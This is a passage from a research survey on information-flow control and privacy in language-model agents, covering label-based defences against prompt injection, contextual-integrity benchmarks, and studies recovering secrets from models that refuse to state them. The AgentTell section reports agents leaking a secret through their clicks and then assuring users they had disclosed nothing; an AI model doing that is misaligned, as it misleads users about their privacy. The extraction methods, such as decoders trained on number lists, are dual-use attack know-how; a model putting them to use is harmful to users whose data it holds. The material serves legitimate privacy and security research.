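The budget also depends on the questions, since a caller who may ask any yes-or-no question needs only fourteen answers to find the PIN.

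### Limited answers in FIDES

Costa and colleagues built release by limited output into FIDES. When the main model queries the separate, tool-less model about data hidden in a variable, it can specify the form of the answer, such as yes or no, or one item from a list. Software enforces this form by constrained decoding, which at each step excludes every token that would break it.

FIDES adds the answer's type to its label. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit and a choice from *n* options at most log₂ *n* bits, while free text has no fixed limit. A policy can therefore allow a yes-or-no answer where it would block free text from the same source.

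In one example, a user asks the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and create a calendar event if there is one. The separate model reads the emails and answers yes or no, and the main model sees only this answer. If the answer is yes, the separate model extracts the date, time and participants into a variable, which FIDES passes to the calendar tool. An email's sender might change the answer or falsify the details, but they can't show the main model a new instruction.

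The limit on each answer holds however badly the separate model behaves. But Costa and colleagues' theorem on explicit secrecy doesn't count the bits that accumulate across answers. Under the rules for combining labels, two yes-or-no answers together still have the type yes-or-no, so the policy treats fourteen answers that together reveal a PIN the same as one answer. The type also doesn't show what the bit is about, and a single bit can reveal whether Alex has cancer.

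Garby and colleagues object that nobody can tell from a given run whether a value that passed was the intended release or a leak in the same form. There is also no evidence yet on how constrained decoding performs in AgentDojo, because Costa and colleagues left it out of their tests on the grounds that most of the tasks didn't need it.

### Explicit relabelling in LLMbda

Garby and colleagues make every exception an explicit command in the program. In LLMbda, each label records both trust (integrity) and secrecy (confidentiality), and the command "endorse" changes only the integrity part. For example, an agent might have an isolated model sort an incoming email into one of several fixed categories, then endorse the category so that it can be the subject of a reply. A reviewer can find all such exceptions by searching the program for the command.

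Garby and colleagues proved that an attacker can't use this command to leak secrets, even by choosing all the untrusted inputs. The command also has no effect if untrusted data determined whether it ran, because its result then keeps the untrusted label.

To release Alex's free hour, the agent needs the opposite command, "declassify", which lowers secrecy and leaves trust unchanged. The same theorem, with the two parts of the label swapped, guarantees that releasing secrets can't make untrusted data count as trusted. It doesn't limit how much the agent releases, so whoever writes the policy has to set that limit.

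Garby and colleagues sketch two restrictions on relabelling. One relabels a value as trusted only if it is on a fixed list. The other marks each relabelled value and stops the run if the program tries to relabel anything derived from it. They built both without changing the language, so their theorems still apply. They have not yet proved a bound on how much influence the restrictions let through.

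Garby and colleagues' banking tests show why agents need exceptions. Without the endorse command, their agent Randori completed 30 of 48 runs instead of 36 with one model, and 26 instead of 31 with another. Those differences are within the margin of error, but some tasks, such as paying the bill described in a file, are impossible without relabelling. The relabelled values were account numbers and payment amounts, which have too many possible values for a short list. Garby and colleagues argue that the user authorised the exception by asking the agent to pay the bill in the file, and the proof assumes that permission.

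### Contextual integrity and its benchmarks

Lan and colleagues' training is based on contextual integrity, a theory of which releases of information are appropriate that Helen Nissenbaum set out in the *Washington Law Review* in 2004. The theory equates privacy not with secrecy but with information flows that fit the norms of their setting.

Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025), in *Position*, describe an information flow with five parameters: the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the condition under which it passes. For example, a patient (sender and subject) gives medical data (type) to a doctor (recipient) for a check-up (condition). If any of the five changes, people's expectations may change too, according to *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022). An agent may tell Marco when Alex is free so that they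 can arrange a meeting, but it should not tell a former partner whom Alex is avoiding.

The theory also includes a test of whether the norms themselves are legitimate. A new flow of information may break a norm and still be justified, depending on who gains and loses, how it affects values such as fairness, and whether it serves the purposes of the setting. Norms also differ from preferences. American doctors must report certain diseases even if the patient objects, because reporting serves public health.

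Benchmarks use this theory to score models. Many PrivacyLens cases take their sender, recipient and condition from American laws on health, education and financial records, and crowdworkers filled in the type of information and its subject. CIMemories, by Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025), tests how models use long-term memory. As *Privacy Collapse* (2026) describes it, the benchmark gives a model a synthetic user's profile and tasks such as applying for a bank loan. Labels mark whether sharing each fact in the profile is appropriate for each task. A successful agent completes the task without using the facts marked inappropriate.

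*Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) reports that the released data is missing many labels and includes some memories that make sense only alongside others.

Shvartzshnaider and Duddu object to how researchers apply the theory. They examined nine projects, including PrivacyLens but not CIMemories, which came later. Seven described information flows with all five parameters, but all nine used a substitute for norms, such as laws, survey answers or general instructions to share as little as possible. None assessed whether its norms were legitimate. A law can permit something that violates privacy, such as photographing a stranger on a train.

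They also found that none of the projects checked whether rewording the prompt changed the results, although models' judgments of appropriateness do change with wording. They don't reject the projects' results, but they want researchers to claim only what their tests measured. A score based on health-privacy law is useful to a hospital because it can show whether an agent follows that law, but it can't show that each release was right.

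### Norms as specifications, and releases that add up

"Share what the meeting requires" is a reasonable norm, but it doesn't define the function *g*, because it doesn't determine which calendars must produce identical replies. For scheduling, an author can turn the norm into a function, such as one that returns the first free hour. There is no obvious function for a letter that asks a landlord for more time to pay the rent.

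The benchmarks avoid this problem by judging each text separately, so a perfect score on CIMemories would not show that an agent satisfies even delimited release. Fairoze and colleagues have inferred facts about users from routine outputs, most of which would pass a judge that sees one text at a time.

Norms also tend to apply to one information flow at a time, while an observer can combine several flows. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces MemJoin, a benchmark that tests whether agents themselves combine information across sessions. One session might record the date of a user's appointment, another the code used to book it, and a third a public directory entry showing that the code means counselling at a certain clinic. No session alone reveals that the user will attend counselling there on that date. The user later asks for something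 ordinary, such as a packing list, and the benchmark checks whether the agent's answer states the full connection.

Yang and colleagues tested six memory systems on 288 synthetic cases, using the small model Qwen3.5-9B, which they told not to volunteer private facts. They counted a case as disclosed if at least two of three answers stated the person, service, place and date. This happened in 5.9% to 13.9% of cases, depending on the memory system, and in 22.9% when the model had the full history. The model completed at most about a fifth of the tasks, so these rates are weak evidence about stronger models. But the cases show a weakness in labelling. If a developer marks each of a case's three records as public, the join of their labels is also public, so a label check lets the combination through.

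Training can reduce disclosure that builds up over many tasks. *It Takes Two* (2026) measured the share of facts that a small model leaked inappropriately at least once on CIMemories. After 48 tasks, the share was about 26% for the original model and 21% after the reinforcement learning that Lan describes. A newer training method kept it below 5%. This is a large improvement, but a low measured rate does not guarantee that disclosure will stay within a set budget.

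### Letting a trained model decide under a cap

The rules don't settle every case. Asking Alex to decide the rest scales poorly, so a trained model could decide them instead, with ordinary code limiting the damage from bad decisions.

To answer Marco's request, the model could read Alex's calendar and choose one of 40 working hours or "none". The code would insert the choice into a fixed email and send it to Marco after a fixed delay. With 41 possible answers, each reply can carry at most log₂ 41 ≈ 5.36 bits and can multiply Marco's chance of guessing any fact about the calendar by at most 41. These limits hold even if Marco's email hijacks the model, because they depend only on the number of possible answers.

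The developer's code must also keep the PIN out of the model's context and limit how many replies Marco can get. If the context included the four-digit PIN, a hijacked model could encode it in three replies, which allow 41³ = 68,921 combinations, more than the 10,000 possible PINs. A random 128-bit key would take 24 replies. With both limits in place, training affects whether the model picks a sensible hour, but if training fails, the model can't reveal more than the cap allows.

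This works less well for the letter to the landlord. A page of free text can hold any short secret, so counting possible outputs gives no useful limit on what can leak. The code can still restrict the recipient and the facts in the model's context. If Alex would accept the landlord knowing all of those facts, the model can safely decide which to include. If the context also contains Alex's diagnosis, keeping it out of the letter again depends on training. Even training unrelated to privacy can later undo that restraint. In an example from *Privacy Collapse*, a model fine-tuned to be more helpful volunteers a family inheritance dispute in a visa application.

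A trained model can therefore make the decision when the owner would accept every output that the check permits. Alex might accept a clinic receiving their whole medical history, since at worst the clinic learns more than it needed. Alex would not accept the landlord receiving it, so the caps have to differ between recipients, and Alex or the developer has to set them.

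## What models that refuse still reveal, and how training changes it

An assistant that knows Alex's diagnosis while it writes to the landlord will usually avoid stating it. In 2026, two groups of researchers tested whether an outsider could still work out a secret from answers that never state it. One group used numbers and the other used words. Both succeeded with most of the models they tested, but how much leaked depended heavily on what they asked the models to write.

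### Secret numbers

Fairoze and colleagues gave each of eight models a random one-, two-, four- or eight-digit number and told it to keep the number private. They then sent harmless requests from 18 templates. Six templates asked for many numbers, mostly of the same length as the secret, for instance in a list or a table. The others asked for things like a single random digit, a recipe or a short creative paragraph. For each model and length, the researchers drew 1,000 secrets and collected ten answers per secret to each request. They fine-tuned small language models, which they call decoders, to guess the digits from the answers, and tested them on a held-out tenth of the sample. As a check, they trained other decoders on shuffled secrets, so that the answers were no longer matched to the right numbers. These decoders beat chance by at most two percentage points.

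The table gives the best result for seven of the models. The last column shows the decoder's remaining uncertainty about a two-digit secret. It would be 6.64 bits if the answers revealed nothing, and zero if the decoder always gave the correct secret a probability of 1.

| Model | One-digit secrets recovered | Uncertainty left, two-digit secret |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 0.54 bits |
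| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 2.06 bits |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 2.94 bits |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 3.09 bits |
| Grok 4 | 100% | 5.21 bits |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 99% | 6.52 bits |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37% | 6.62 bits |

The eighth model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, also leaked every one-digit secret. A decoder can rank the right digit first while still giving other digits some probability, so some uncertainty remains for Opus 4.6 even though its decoder identified every two-digit secret. On GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6, the best decoders got 99.5% and 98.5% of the individual digits right.

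When the secret number had four digits, which a blind guess gets right once in 10,000 tries, the best attack recovered the whole number 82% of the time on Opus 4.6 and 44% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. On GPT-5.4 it recovered 63% of the individual digits. Choosing each request based on the digits already recovered helped on Opus 4.6 but not on Gemini 3.1 Pro, where it recovered only 23% of the numbers. When the number had eight digits, the best result was on Gemini 3.1 Pro, where 41% of the digits were recovered, compared with 10% by chance. The leading digits leaked most, and the decoder got Gemini 3.1 Pro's first digit right every time.

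Fairoze and colleagues call Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano resistant because the attack never beat chance at guessing their whole secrets when these had four or more digits. But with eight-digit secrets, the best decoder still guessed the first digit more than 30% of the time for Grok 4.1 Fast and 19% of the time for GPT-5.4 nano. The 19% may be luck. It is the best score from many combinations of request and decoder, each tested on about 100 secrets, and the best of a hundred decoders guessing at random would reach about 18%. However, the 37% score on GPT-5.4 nano's one-digit secrets is well beyond luck, so none of the eight models satisfies probabilistic noninterference.

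In a further test on personal assistants, the attacker manipulated the model more actively. Neither Claude Opus 4.6 nor Gemini 3.1 Pro disclosed a Social Security number on request, but the attacker recovered the first digit in 97.1% of trials with Claude and 88.6% with Gemini. Among the trials where the attacker recovered the first digit, it also recovered the other eight in 76.5% with Claude and 46.8% with Gemini.

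### How far the number results reach

These are best cases for the attacker, who knows how long the secret is and which model holds it, and can practise cheaply on that model beforehand. At list prices, the full set of practice queries for a two-digit secret cost from $3.47 for GPT-5.4 nano to $523 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the resulting decoder works against every user of the same model.

The type of request affects leakage the most. Requests for lists of numbers produced nearly all of it, while open-ended writing and two-turn conversations revealed almost nothing about a two-digit secret. A stranger can ask for lists if they can message the assistant, but not if they only receive its letters.

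Even ordinary requests can leak some information about a secret, however. Fairoze and colleagues also tested 178 real requests from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with chatbots, using a one-digit secret. They deleted every digit from the answers before giving them to a decoder, so it had to rely on features such as length, style and meaning. The best of these decoders still identified the secret in 79% of cases for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, 61% for Opus 4.6 and 26% for GPT-5.4 nano, where chance is 10%. For GPT-5.4, a decoder that used features of the answers' length was right 41% of the time. There were only 80 test cases per model, and all ten possible secrets appeared in the decoder's training data. The results show that answers to real requests depend on the secret in ways that a search for digits would miss, but not that anyone could recover a long number from them.

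### Memories about a user

A second experiment used personal facts instead of numbers. Fairoze and colleagues took 15 facts about one fictional user from CIMemories, put a random selection of them in the context of Claude Opus 4.6, and gave it everyday writing tasks. A decoder then predicted whether each fact had been in the context. Its advantage, the rate at which it predicted "present" for facts that were there minus the rate for facts that were absent, was 0.319. DeepSeek-R1, a language model they asked to look for stated facts, scored 0.058.

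In one example, an email explaining a change in someone's productivity mentions four days of leave for court appearances, which both readers noticed. The context also recorded that the user had read two books on adoption. The email never mentions the books, and only the trained decoder detected that this fact was in the context.

The gap between the two scores exaggerates the decoder's lead. DeepSeek-R1 marked only 2.4% of the absent facts as present, while the decoder marked about 32% of them. At the same false-alarm rate as DeepSeek-R1, the decoder detected 14.0% of the facts that were present, against DeepSeek-R1's 8.2%. That is 1.7 times as many, compared with more than five times in the headline figures. The score also doesn't separate facts the task called for from facts that should have stayed out, so it measures influence rather than misconduct. All 15 facts belong to one profile,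 so nobody knows how well the result would carry over to other users.

### A secret word and a story

In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, by Holtzman and West, a model is given one of 15 secret words, such as "violin", "patience" or "invoice", and is told to write a short story without mentioning the word or hinting at it. A reader, by default the same model, then sees two stories written with different secret words and picks the one that goes with a given word. Random guessing would be right half the time. Unlike the decoders for numbers, the reader has no special training.

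None of the stories contained the secret word. The table shows how often the reader matched the word to the right story, first for stories written under the ordinary instruction, then for stories written under a stronger instruction to avoid every theme, image or word choice connected with the secret. The last column shows how often a reader who saw one story, written under the ordinary instruction, named the exact word within 20 guesses.

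| Model | "Do not mention or hint" | "Actively avoid" | Exact word named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79.3% | 26.7% | 8 of 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.1% | 25.0% | 14 of 30 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.6% | 47.5% | 13 of 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.5% | 26.0% | 8 of 30 |
| Grok 4 | 63.9% | 30.3% | 1 of 30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.6% | 21.0% | 0 of 30 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.9% | 8.8% | 1 of 30 |

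When its secret was "lighthouse", Opus 4.6 wrote about an old man who climbs a spiral staircase to polish a great lens. When it was told to avoid everything connected with "patience", it wrote about a man who smashes a plate and drives off at ninety miles an hour.

A score far below 50% is as informative as one far above it. Under the stronger order, the reader picked the wrong GPT-5.4 story 91% of the time, so anyone who reversed the reader's answers would have been right just as often. An outsider could find out whether to reverse them by first testing the same model with words of their own. The stronger order did make the word much harder to name outright, as correct guesses across all seven models fell from 45 in 210 to 2 in 210.

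Sonnet 4.6's stories showed a version of the missing-PIN problem. Under the stronger order, it set at least ten of its 15 stories in a lighthouse for every secret except "lighthouse", when it wrote about a hospital waiting room instead. Someone who had read enough of these stories could recognize that secret from the absence of a lighthouse.

Short jokes didn't help the reader identify the secret word, and scores stayed between 46% and 55%. Opus 4.6 told the same joke about atoms for 11 of the 15 words and a library joke for the other four. But with no secret in its instructions, it told the library joke every time, so the atoms joke suggested that it was holding a secret, although not which one. The difference may come from the wording of the instructions rather than the secret, but a reader who looks for themes would miss it either way.

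Essays fell in between, and only Llama 4's leaked clearly. Holtzman and West found more leakage from every model when they put the word in the user's message instead of the system prompt, and the reader's score on DeepSeek's stories rose to 94%. They also gave the models a second word to think about as a decoy. With Llama 4, the reader's score on the real secret fell to 51%, but the reader detected the decoy 71% of the time. Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek shifted partway, and Sonnet 4.6 hardly at all. A decoy seems to work by giving the story another subject, which suggests that a long and varied context might hide a secret better than these short prompts did.

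The exact percentages are less certain than they look. Each score comes from 420 comparisons, but these reuse the same 15 words in different pairs and orders, so they are far from independent. With 15 words drawn at random from a frequency list, four of the models scored between 60% and 70%, lower than with the chosen words but still above chance. Scores also depend on which model reads the stories, and no human readers took part. Opus 4.6 matched DeepSeek's stories correctly 87% of the time, compared with 78% when DeepSeek read its own.

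### Suppression as an explanation

Fairoze and colleagues think the number leak comes mainly from suppression, in which a model avoids the value it protects. On their scale, which reaches 1 if the model never writes its secret, Opus 4.6 scored 0.63 and GPT-5.4 0.69.

Ranking the eight models by suppression gives nearly the same order as ranking them by leakage, with a rank correlation of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. Most of that correlation comes from the gap between models that leak a lot and models that barely leak. Among the three leakiest of the eight, it falls to 0.50 because one neighbouring pair is swapped. Opus 4.6 suppresses its secret slightly less than GPT-5.4 does, yet leaks more. Suppression may therefore distinguish models that leak a lot from models that barely leak, but it hasn't been shown to predict how much a leaky model will leak.

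A better test put other numbers of the same length in the context next to the secret. On four of the six models still available, the decoder identified the protected number far more often than chance and the unprotected ones about as often as chance. Gemini 3.1 Pro never wrote its protected number, and Opus 4.6 wrote its protected number two to eleven times less often than the other numbers. This is good evidence that telling a model to protect a number changes how the model treats it, but weaker evidence that unprotected numbers leave no trace, because the researchers had trained the decoder to find protected ones.

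Fairoze and colleagues also ran this test with a two-digit secret hidden in a memory file among other personal details, which is closer to how a real assistant would hold it. Recovery fell from 38% to 3% on Opus 4.6 and from 49% to 1%, the level of chance, on GPT-5.4, but stayed at 60% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. In a larger run with four-digit secrets in this hardest setting, the decoder still recovered 0.3% of the numbers on Opus 4.6 and 1.2% on Gemini 3.1 Pro, about 30 and 115 times chance.

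Avoiding the exact secret can't fully explain the leak. The most successful attack on four-digit secrets asked Opus 4.6 for about 100 numbers per digit. If 100 numbers were drawn evenly from 10,000 possibilities, any given number would appear only about 0.01 times on average, so its absence would be undetectable. The attack could use a missing number to find the last digit, because by then it had narrowed the range to ten numbers. Finding the first digit must have relied on a broader pattern, such as a tendency to avoid numbers that resemble the secret. The WildChat test also suggests that the secret influences more than which numbers are missing, because the decoders saw no digits at all.

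Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, found both kinds of trace, a conspicuously absent word and a slightly stronger theme, in text from a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. They asked it, for example, to describe an arctic environment, with or without an order not to mention white bears. The forbidden thing came up in 10% of the texts written without the order and in none of those written with it. Yet the texts written under the order were slightly closer in meaning to the forbidden thing, by about a quarter of a standard deviation.

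They could also read the forbidden concept from the model's internal activity. It was easier to read when the prompt forbade it than when the prompt never mentioned it, but generally harder than when the prompt asked for it. So they did not find the full rebound that psychologists describe in people who try not to think of a white bear. *Don't Think of the White Bear* (2025) looks for such a rebound in the model's word probabilities, and notes that these may not show how the rebound would appear in finished text.

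### Stronger instructions

If suppression causes the leak, a more forceful order could make the leak worse. Fairoze and colleagues trained a decoder for each model on its answers under their standard order, then tested the decoder on answers under other wordings. The table shows the share of digits the decoder got right for a two-digit secret, where chance is 10%.

| Model | Long formal policy | Standard order | One line | Memory file |
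|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 64% | 43% | 5% | 4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 62% | 42% | 17% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68% | 70% | 69% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 30% | 23% | 24% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26% | 11% | 1% | 3% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 6% | 5% | 5% | 4% |

On Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the formal policy made the secret easier to recover than the standard order did, even though the decoder had not been trained on answers written under that policy. Gemini 3.1 Pro suppressed its secret almost completely under every wording, and the amount it leaked was about the same for each.

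The low scores on the right are weaker evidence. A decoder that fails on answers given under a one-line order might do better if trained on such answers. The test also used only ten held-out secrets per model, which is probably why some scores fall well below chance. The formal policy differs in content as well as tone, because it also forbids the model to output any part of the secret, and that ban can widen the leak. Developers might reduce this leak by shortening their instructions, but the table reports a small test, and nobody checked whether the models still refuse direct requests as reliably under the shorter wording.

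Stories gave the opposite result. Holtzman and West also told models "Your word is X" without ordering them to hide it, and readers then scored 97% to 100% at matching stories by Llama 4, DeepSeek, Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The order not to reveal the word lowered scores by 20 to 27 percentage points for the first three models. For GPT-5.4, it lowered the score from 99% to 42%, slightly below the neutral point. For Opus 4.6, the score was 78% with or without the order.

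The two results are consistent if an instruction to keep a secret pushes the text away from it. A word in the prompt pulls a story towards it, so some push away helps, but too much overshoots. A number in the prompt has less effect on a list of random numbers, so the push itself causes most of the leak. In both cases, secrecy would require the model to write exactly what it would have written without the secret, and no instruction in either study achieved that reliably.

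### What further training does

Training teaches models to follow such orders more closely, which could reduce the leak in stories but increase it in numbers. The most direct evidence comes from OLMo-3-32B-Think, an open model whose developers published versions from several stages of its training. Fairoze and colleagues measured leakage from two-digit secrets at each stage and found that it grew over the course of training. For the base model, which had learned only to continue text, the decoder was left with 2.91 bits of uncertainty about the secret. Supervised fine-tuning lowered this by 0.98 bits. Direct preference optimization made almost no difference, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers lowered it by another 0.52 bits, to 1.37.

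This result is limited evidence about refusal training, because the later stages taught the model many things at once, including reasoning and general obedience. Nobody has published a comparison of two copies of one model, only one of them trained to protect secrets, which would isolate the effect of that training. The base model also leaked more than half of the secret's 6.64 bits before it had any such training. The researchers don't report suppression for each stage, so the base model may have leaked in a different way, for instance by repeating the number. No stage rewarded the model for giving the same answers whatever its secret was, so the result isn't evidence against that untried form of training.

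*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) suggests a reason why ordinary training might make a secret easier to detect. West and Potts asked versions of Llama 3.1 for a random whole number from 0 to 10. The base model chose the numbers fairly evenly, while the versions with further training strongly preferred 7. In sequences of ten numbers, the trained versions most often repeated none, whereas random sequences usually contain a few repeats. When a model's lists are this predictable, even a small change caused by the secret stands out. But if the model produces the same text whatever the secret is, as it did with the jokes, predictability can also hide the secret.

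### Model size

Larger models leaked more in both main studies. Holtzman and West found no leakage in stories by Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, but 84% correct matches for the 70-billion-parameter model. Among Google's Gemma 3 models, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 59%, while the 12- and 27-billion-parameter models scored 83% to 84%. In the number tests, GPT-5.4 leaked far more than GPT-5.4 nano, and Opus 4.6 leaked more than Sonnet 4.6.

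If the small models also read their own stories, as was the default, their low scores may partly reflect trouble detecting the secret rather than success in hiding it. Ramnauth and Scassellati did detect a small shift in their equivalent of the stories with Llama 3.1 8B, the same size and version that showed nothing here. The three Llama models also come from different releases, so they differ in more than size.

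Studies of irrelevant material in the prompt, with no secret involved, disagree about whether it affects larger models more. *Scaling Down Semantic Leakage* (2025) found that among Qwen2.5 models below 7 billion parameters, leakage tended to grow with size, but the second-largest model usually leaked most. *Am I Blue or Is My Hobby Counting Teardrops?* (2025) tested whether an irrelevant happy or sad sentence changed the mood of what a model wrote next. In the small Llama and Qwen models it tested, this effect mostly shrank as the models grew. Adding an instruction to ignore irrelevant information had no consistent effect.

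Fairoze and colleagues also write that more capable models leak more. In their tests of eight models, those with higher scores on a public leaderboard produced less varied digits, with a rank correlation of −0.81. But varied digits are not the same as secrecy, and the result loses statistical significance if either of two particular models is left out. They call it suggestive. For now, developers can't assume that the leak will shrink as models improve, but there isn't enough evidence to predict that it will grow.

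### Newer models

The models in both studies are no longer the latest, and nobody appears to have repeated the number test on their successors. The closest thing to a replication is *InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026), which tested five newer models on everyday messages. Kamalika Chaudhuri worked on both *InferPriv* and the number study, so the two are not fully independent.

Each test gave an assistant the memory of a fictional user, including three records that pointed to something sensitive, such as diabetes, a religion or money trouble. The assistant then answered a routine message, for instance about a hotel booking. Huang and colleagues scored only cases where the needs the user stated in those records were irrelevant to the task. Another model, GPT-5.6-Luna, read the reply and made as many as three guesses about the writer. The researchers repeated each test without the sensitive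 records and subtracted the rate of correct guesses in those runs. They sampled five replies per case and counted a leak if any of the five revealed the sensitive fact.

| Model | Fact named, ordinary prompt | Fact inferred, ordinary prompt | Fact named, privacy prompt | Fact inferred, privacy prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 10.3% | 40.8% | 0.0% | 25.2% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% | 26.1% | 0.9% | 16.2% |
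| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.7% | 19.4% | 0.0% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 34.0% | 55.7% | 2.9% | 27.4% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 55.2% | 61.3% | 14.7% | 37.4% |

The privacy prompt told the assistant not to overshare and to include only what the recipient needed. It nearly eliminated open disclosure in three of the five models and made the fact harder to infer in all five, while lowering the task completion rate by at most about two percentage points. But an outsider could still infer the fact in 16% to 37% of cases. More reasoning didn't help GPT-6.1-Sol. Deleting the name of the condition from the records didn't help either, because the remaining details, such as insulin supplies, were enough to shape the reply.

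These leaks are more obvious than the ones in the number study. An assistant asks the hotel for a small fridge for medication, or says that its owner must be back before sundown on Friday, and anyone with general knowledge can infer why. The assistant is trying to help by using facts that nobody asked it to use, so training it to recognize what a task requires might reduce these leaks further. A decoder trained on each model, like those in the number study, might find more than GPT-5.6-Luna did.

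An agent can also give away a secret through what it clicks on. In *AgentTell*, Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues (2026) had browser agents learn a private fact on one website and then complete a task on another. The user had told the agents not to reveal other accounts or personal details to any website. In one task, the agent read that its user was an officer of a trade union, then registered the user for a community event. It could register through the union or choose "Continue without an organization". Agents that had read about an affiliation chose the route that matched it in 90.3% of sessions.

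Over 9,760 sessions with six models, agents that held a secret revealed it this way 61.1% of the time. Even when an agent had written in its own notes that it must not share the secret, it did so 56.7% of the time. In about a third of the sessions with a leak, the agent then assured the user that it had disclosed nothing. Such a leak is an implicit flow, and the agents' obedience to the literal order did little to prevent it. The second website always offered an option that completed the task without revealing anything, so the agents didn't have to choose between privacy and usefulness.

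*SPILLage* (Roh, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in shopping agents built on older OpenAI models. Over 1,080 runs on Amazon and eBay, the agents revealed irrelevant personal details about five times as often through clicks and navigation as through the text they typed. Instructions to protect privacy didn't eliminate the problem and sometimes made it worse. Removing the irrelevant details before the agent started worked better and raised the share of completed tasks by up to 17.9%.

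## Whether information flow through a model call can be measured or bounded

Label tracking blocks even a thank-you note to Marco once the assistant has read Priya's sales figures. If someone could measure or limit how much a secret influenced each reply, the software could release the harmless replies. Researchers have tried several methods. The strictest stop the model from using the secret at all, and the most permissive accept a small share of mistakes.

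### Why the whole output ends up secret

In an ordinary program, the code shows which variables each line uses, so a tracker can follow the data. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, has no such lines. It turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding and revises these lists over dozens of layers. In each layer, components called attention heads give every position in the text a weighted average of information from that position and the ones before it. The weights come from the same exponential formula as the token probabilities, so they are normally above zero. Words after a PIN therefore pick up some information from it, both directly and through the words in between.

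A sound tracker, one that never misses a real dependence, has to mark as secret everything the model writes after reading a secret. *GIF* (Štorek, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) calls this "taint explosion".

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sightline*, estimated how often this blanket marking is wrong. They collected prompts from 2,103 families of open-source code repositories, filled in plausible inputs and ran the prompts on four open models. Three other language models then judged whether each output visibly reflected each input. For 12–14% of the inputs, it did not, so by that standard blanket marking gets about that share of labels wrong for a single call.

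### Leaving the secret out

The simplest way to guarantee that a model's output doesn't depend on a secret is to call the model without the secret, as LLMbda does when it clears a conversation, but then the model can't use the secret either. Ordinary code can insert a password into a login form without showing it to the model, but such code can't decide whether a medical condition matters for a travel booking.

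A developer could instead keep the secret in the context and block attention to it whenever the model writes to an outsider. Xu and colleagues proved that if no chain of attention leads from an input to an output, small changes in the input have no effect on that output. If software sets the blocked attention weights to exactly zero, larger changes have no effect either, because the computation never uses the blocked numbers.

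The block must also cover indirect routes, which include any text whose internal representation drew on the PIN, such as an earlier message in which the assistant mentioned it to its owner. In the open model Qwen3-8B, direct attention from the output to an input carried a median of 71% of the effect of removing that input, so blocking only the direct route would leave a substantial leak. The secret must also take up a fixed number of tokens, or its length could affect the positions of later words. Some newer models need further blocks because they also move information between positions without attention. In Nemotron 3 Nano 4B, for example, only 4 of the 42 layers are attention layers.

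With all these blocks in place, the model writes to the outsider as if the secret were absent, so the developer gains little over leaving the secret out.

For secrets in training data, the equivalent is to keep them in separate parts of the model. *Information Flow Control in Machine Learning through Modular Model Architecture* (Tiwari, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a company whose employees may each see only some of its code. The method starts with a model trained on public data and trains a small add-on, called an expert, for each restricted collection of code. When an employee asks for help, the software chooses a few relevant experts from those the employee may use and combines their predictions.

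Tiwari and colleagues define noninterference by comparing two sets of training data that differ only in collections the user may not see. The model must give each reply the same probability whichever set it was trained on. This also restricts how the software chooses experts. Models made of experts usually learn this choice from all the training data, so the choice could reveal something about a forbidden collection. Tiwari and colleagues instead choose experts by comparing the user's text with a summary of each permitted collection.

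They also offer a faster method, which first sorts all the collections, including the forbidden ones, into clusters. This appears to let forbidden collections affect the reply, because a change in one could alter which permitted collections share a cluster. The slower method doesn't have this problem.

In tests with 50 Reddit communities and 79 code repositories as the restricted collections, the experts improved the models' predictions by 38% for text and 44–62% for code, compared with training on public data alone. Running them in parallel added at most 1.9% to the response time. The main drawback is that no expert can learn from connections between collections. Training a separate model for every combination of access rights would fix this, but 50 collections have 2⁵⁰ combinations. The design also doesn't help an assistant that must use its owner's PIN and hide it from everyone else, unless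 the assistant switches the relevant expert off for outsiders.

### Mixing two distributions

DP-Fusion, a method from Thareja and colleagues, rewrites a document that contains private details while limiting how much those details can affect the output.

1. A person or a program tags the sensitive tokens and sorts them into groups, such as names and dates.
2. The model computes next-token probabilities for a copy of the document with every group blanked out. This is the public distribution.
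3. For each group, the model repeats the calculation on a copy that reveals only that group. This gives a private distribution.
4. Software mixes each private distribution with the public one, giving the private one a weight λ between 0 and 1. It chooses the largest λ that keeps the mixture within a set distance of the public distribution.
5. It averages the mixtures, draws a token, adds it to the new document and starts again from step 2.

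The distance in step 4 is the Rényi divergence of order 2,

*D*(*P* ‖ *Q*) = log Σ *P*(*y*)² / *Q*(*y*).

The software computes it in both directions, and the larger value must stay within the limit.

Suppose the next word can only be "diabetes" or "asthma". The model gives "diabetes" a probability of 20% when the diagnosis is blanked out and 90% when it is visible. If the limit is 0.10, the largest permitted λ is about 0.185, and the mixture gives "diabetes" a probability of about 33%.

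0.185 × 90% + 0.815 × 20% ≈ 33%.

With a limit of 0.01, the probability is only 24%. These are the loosest and strictest limits in the main tests.

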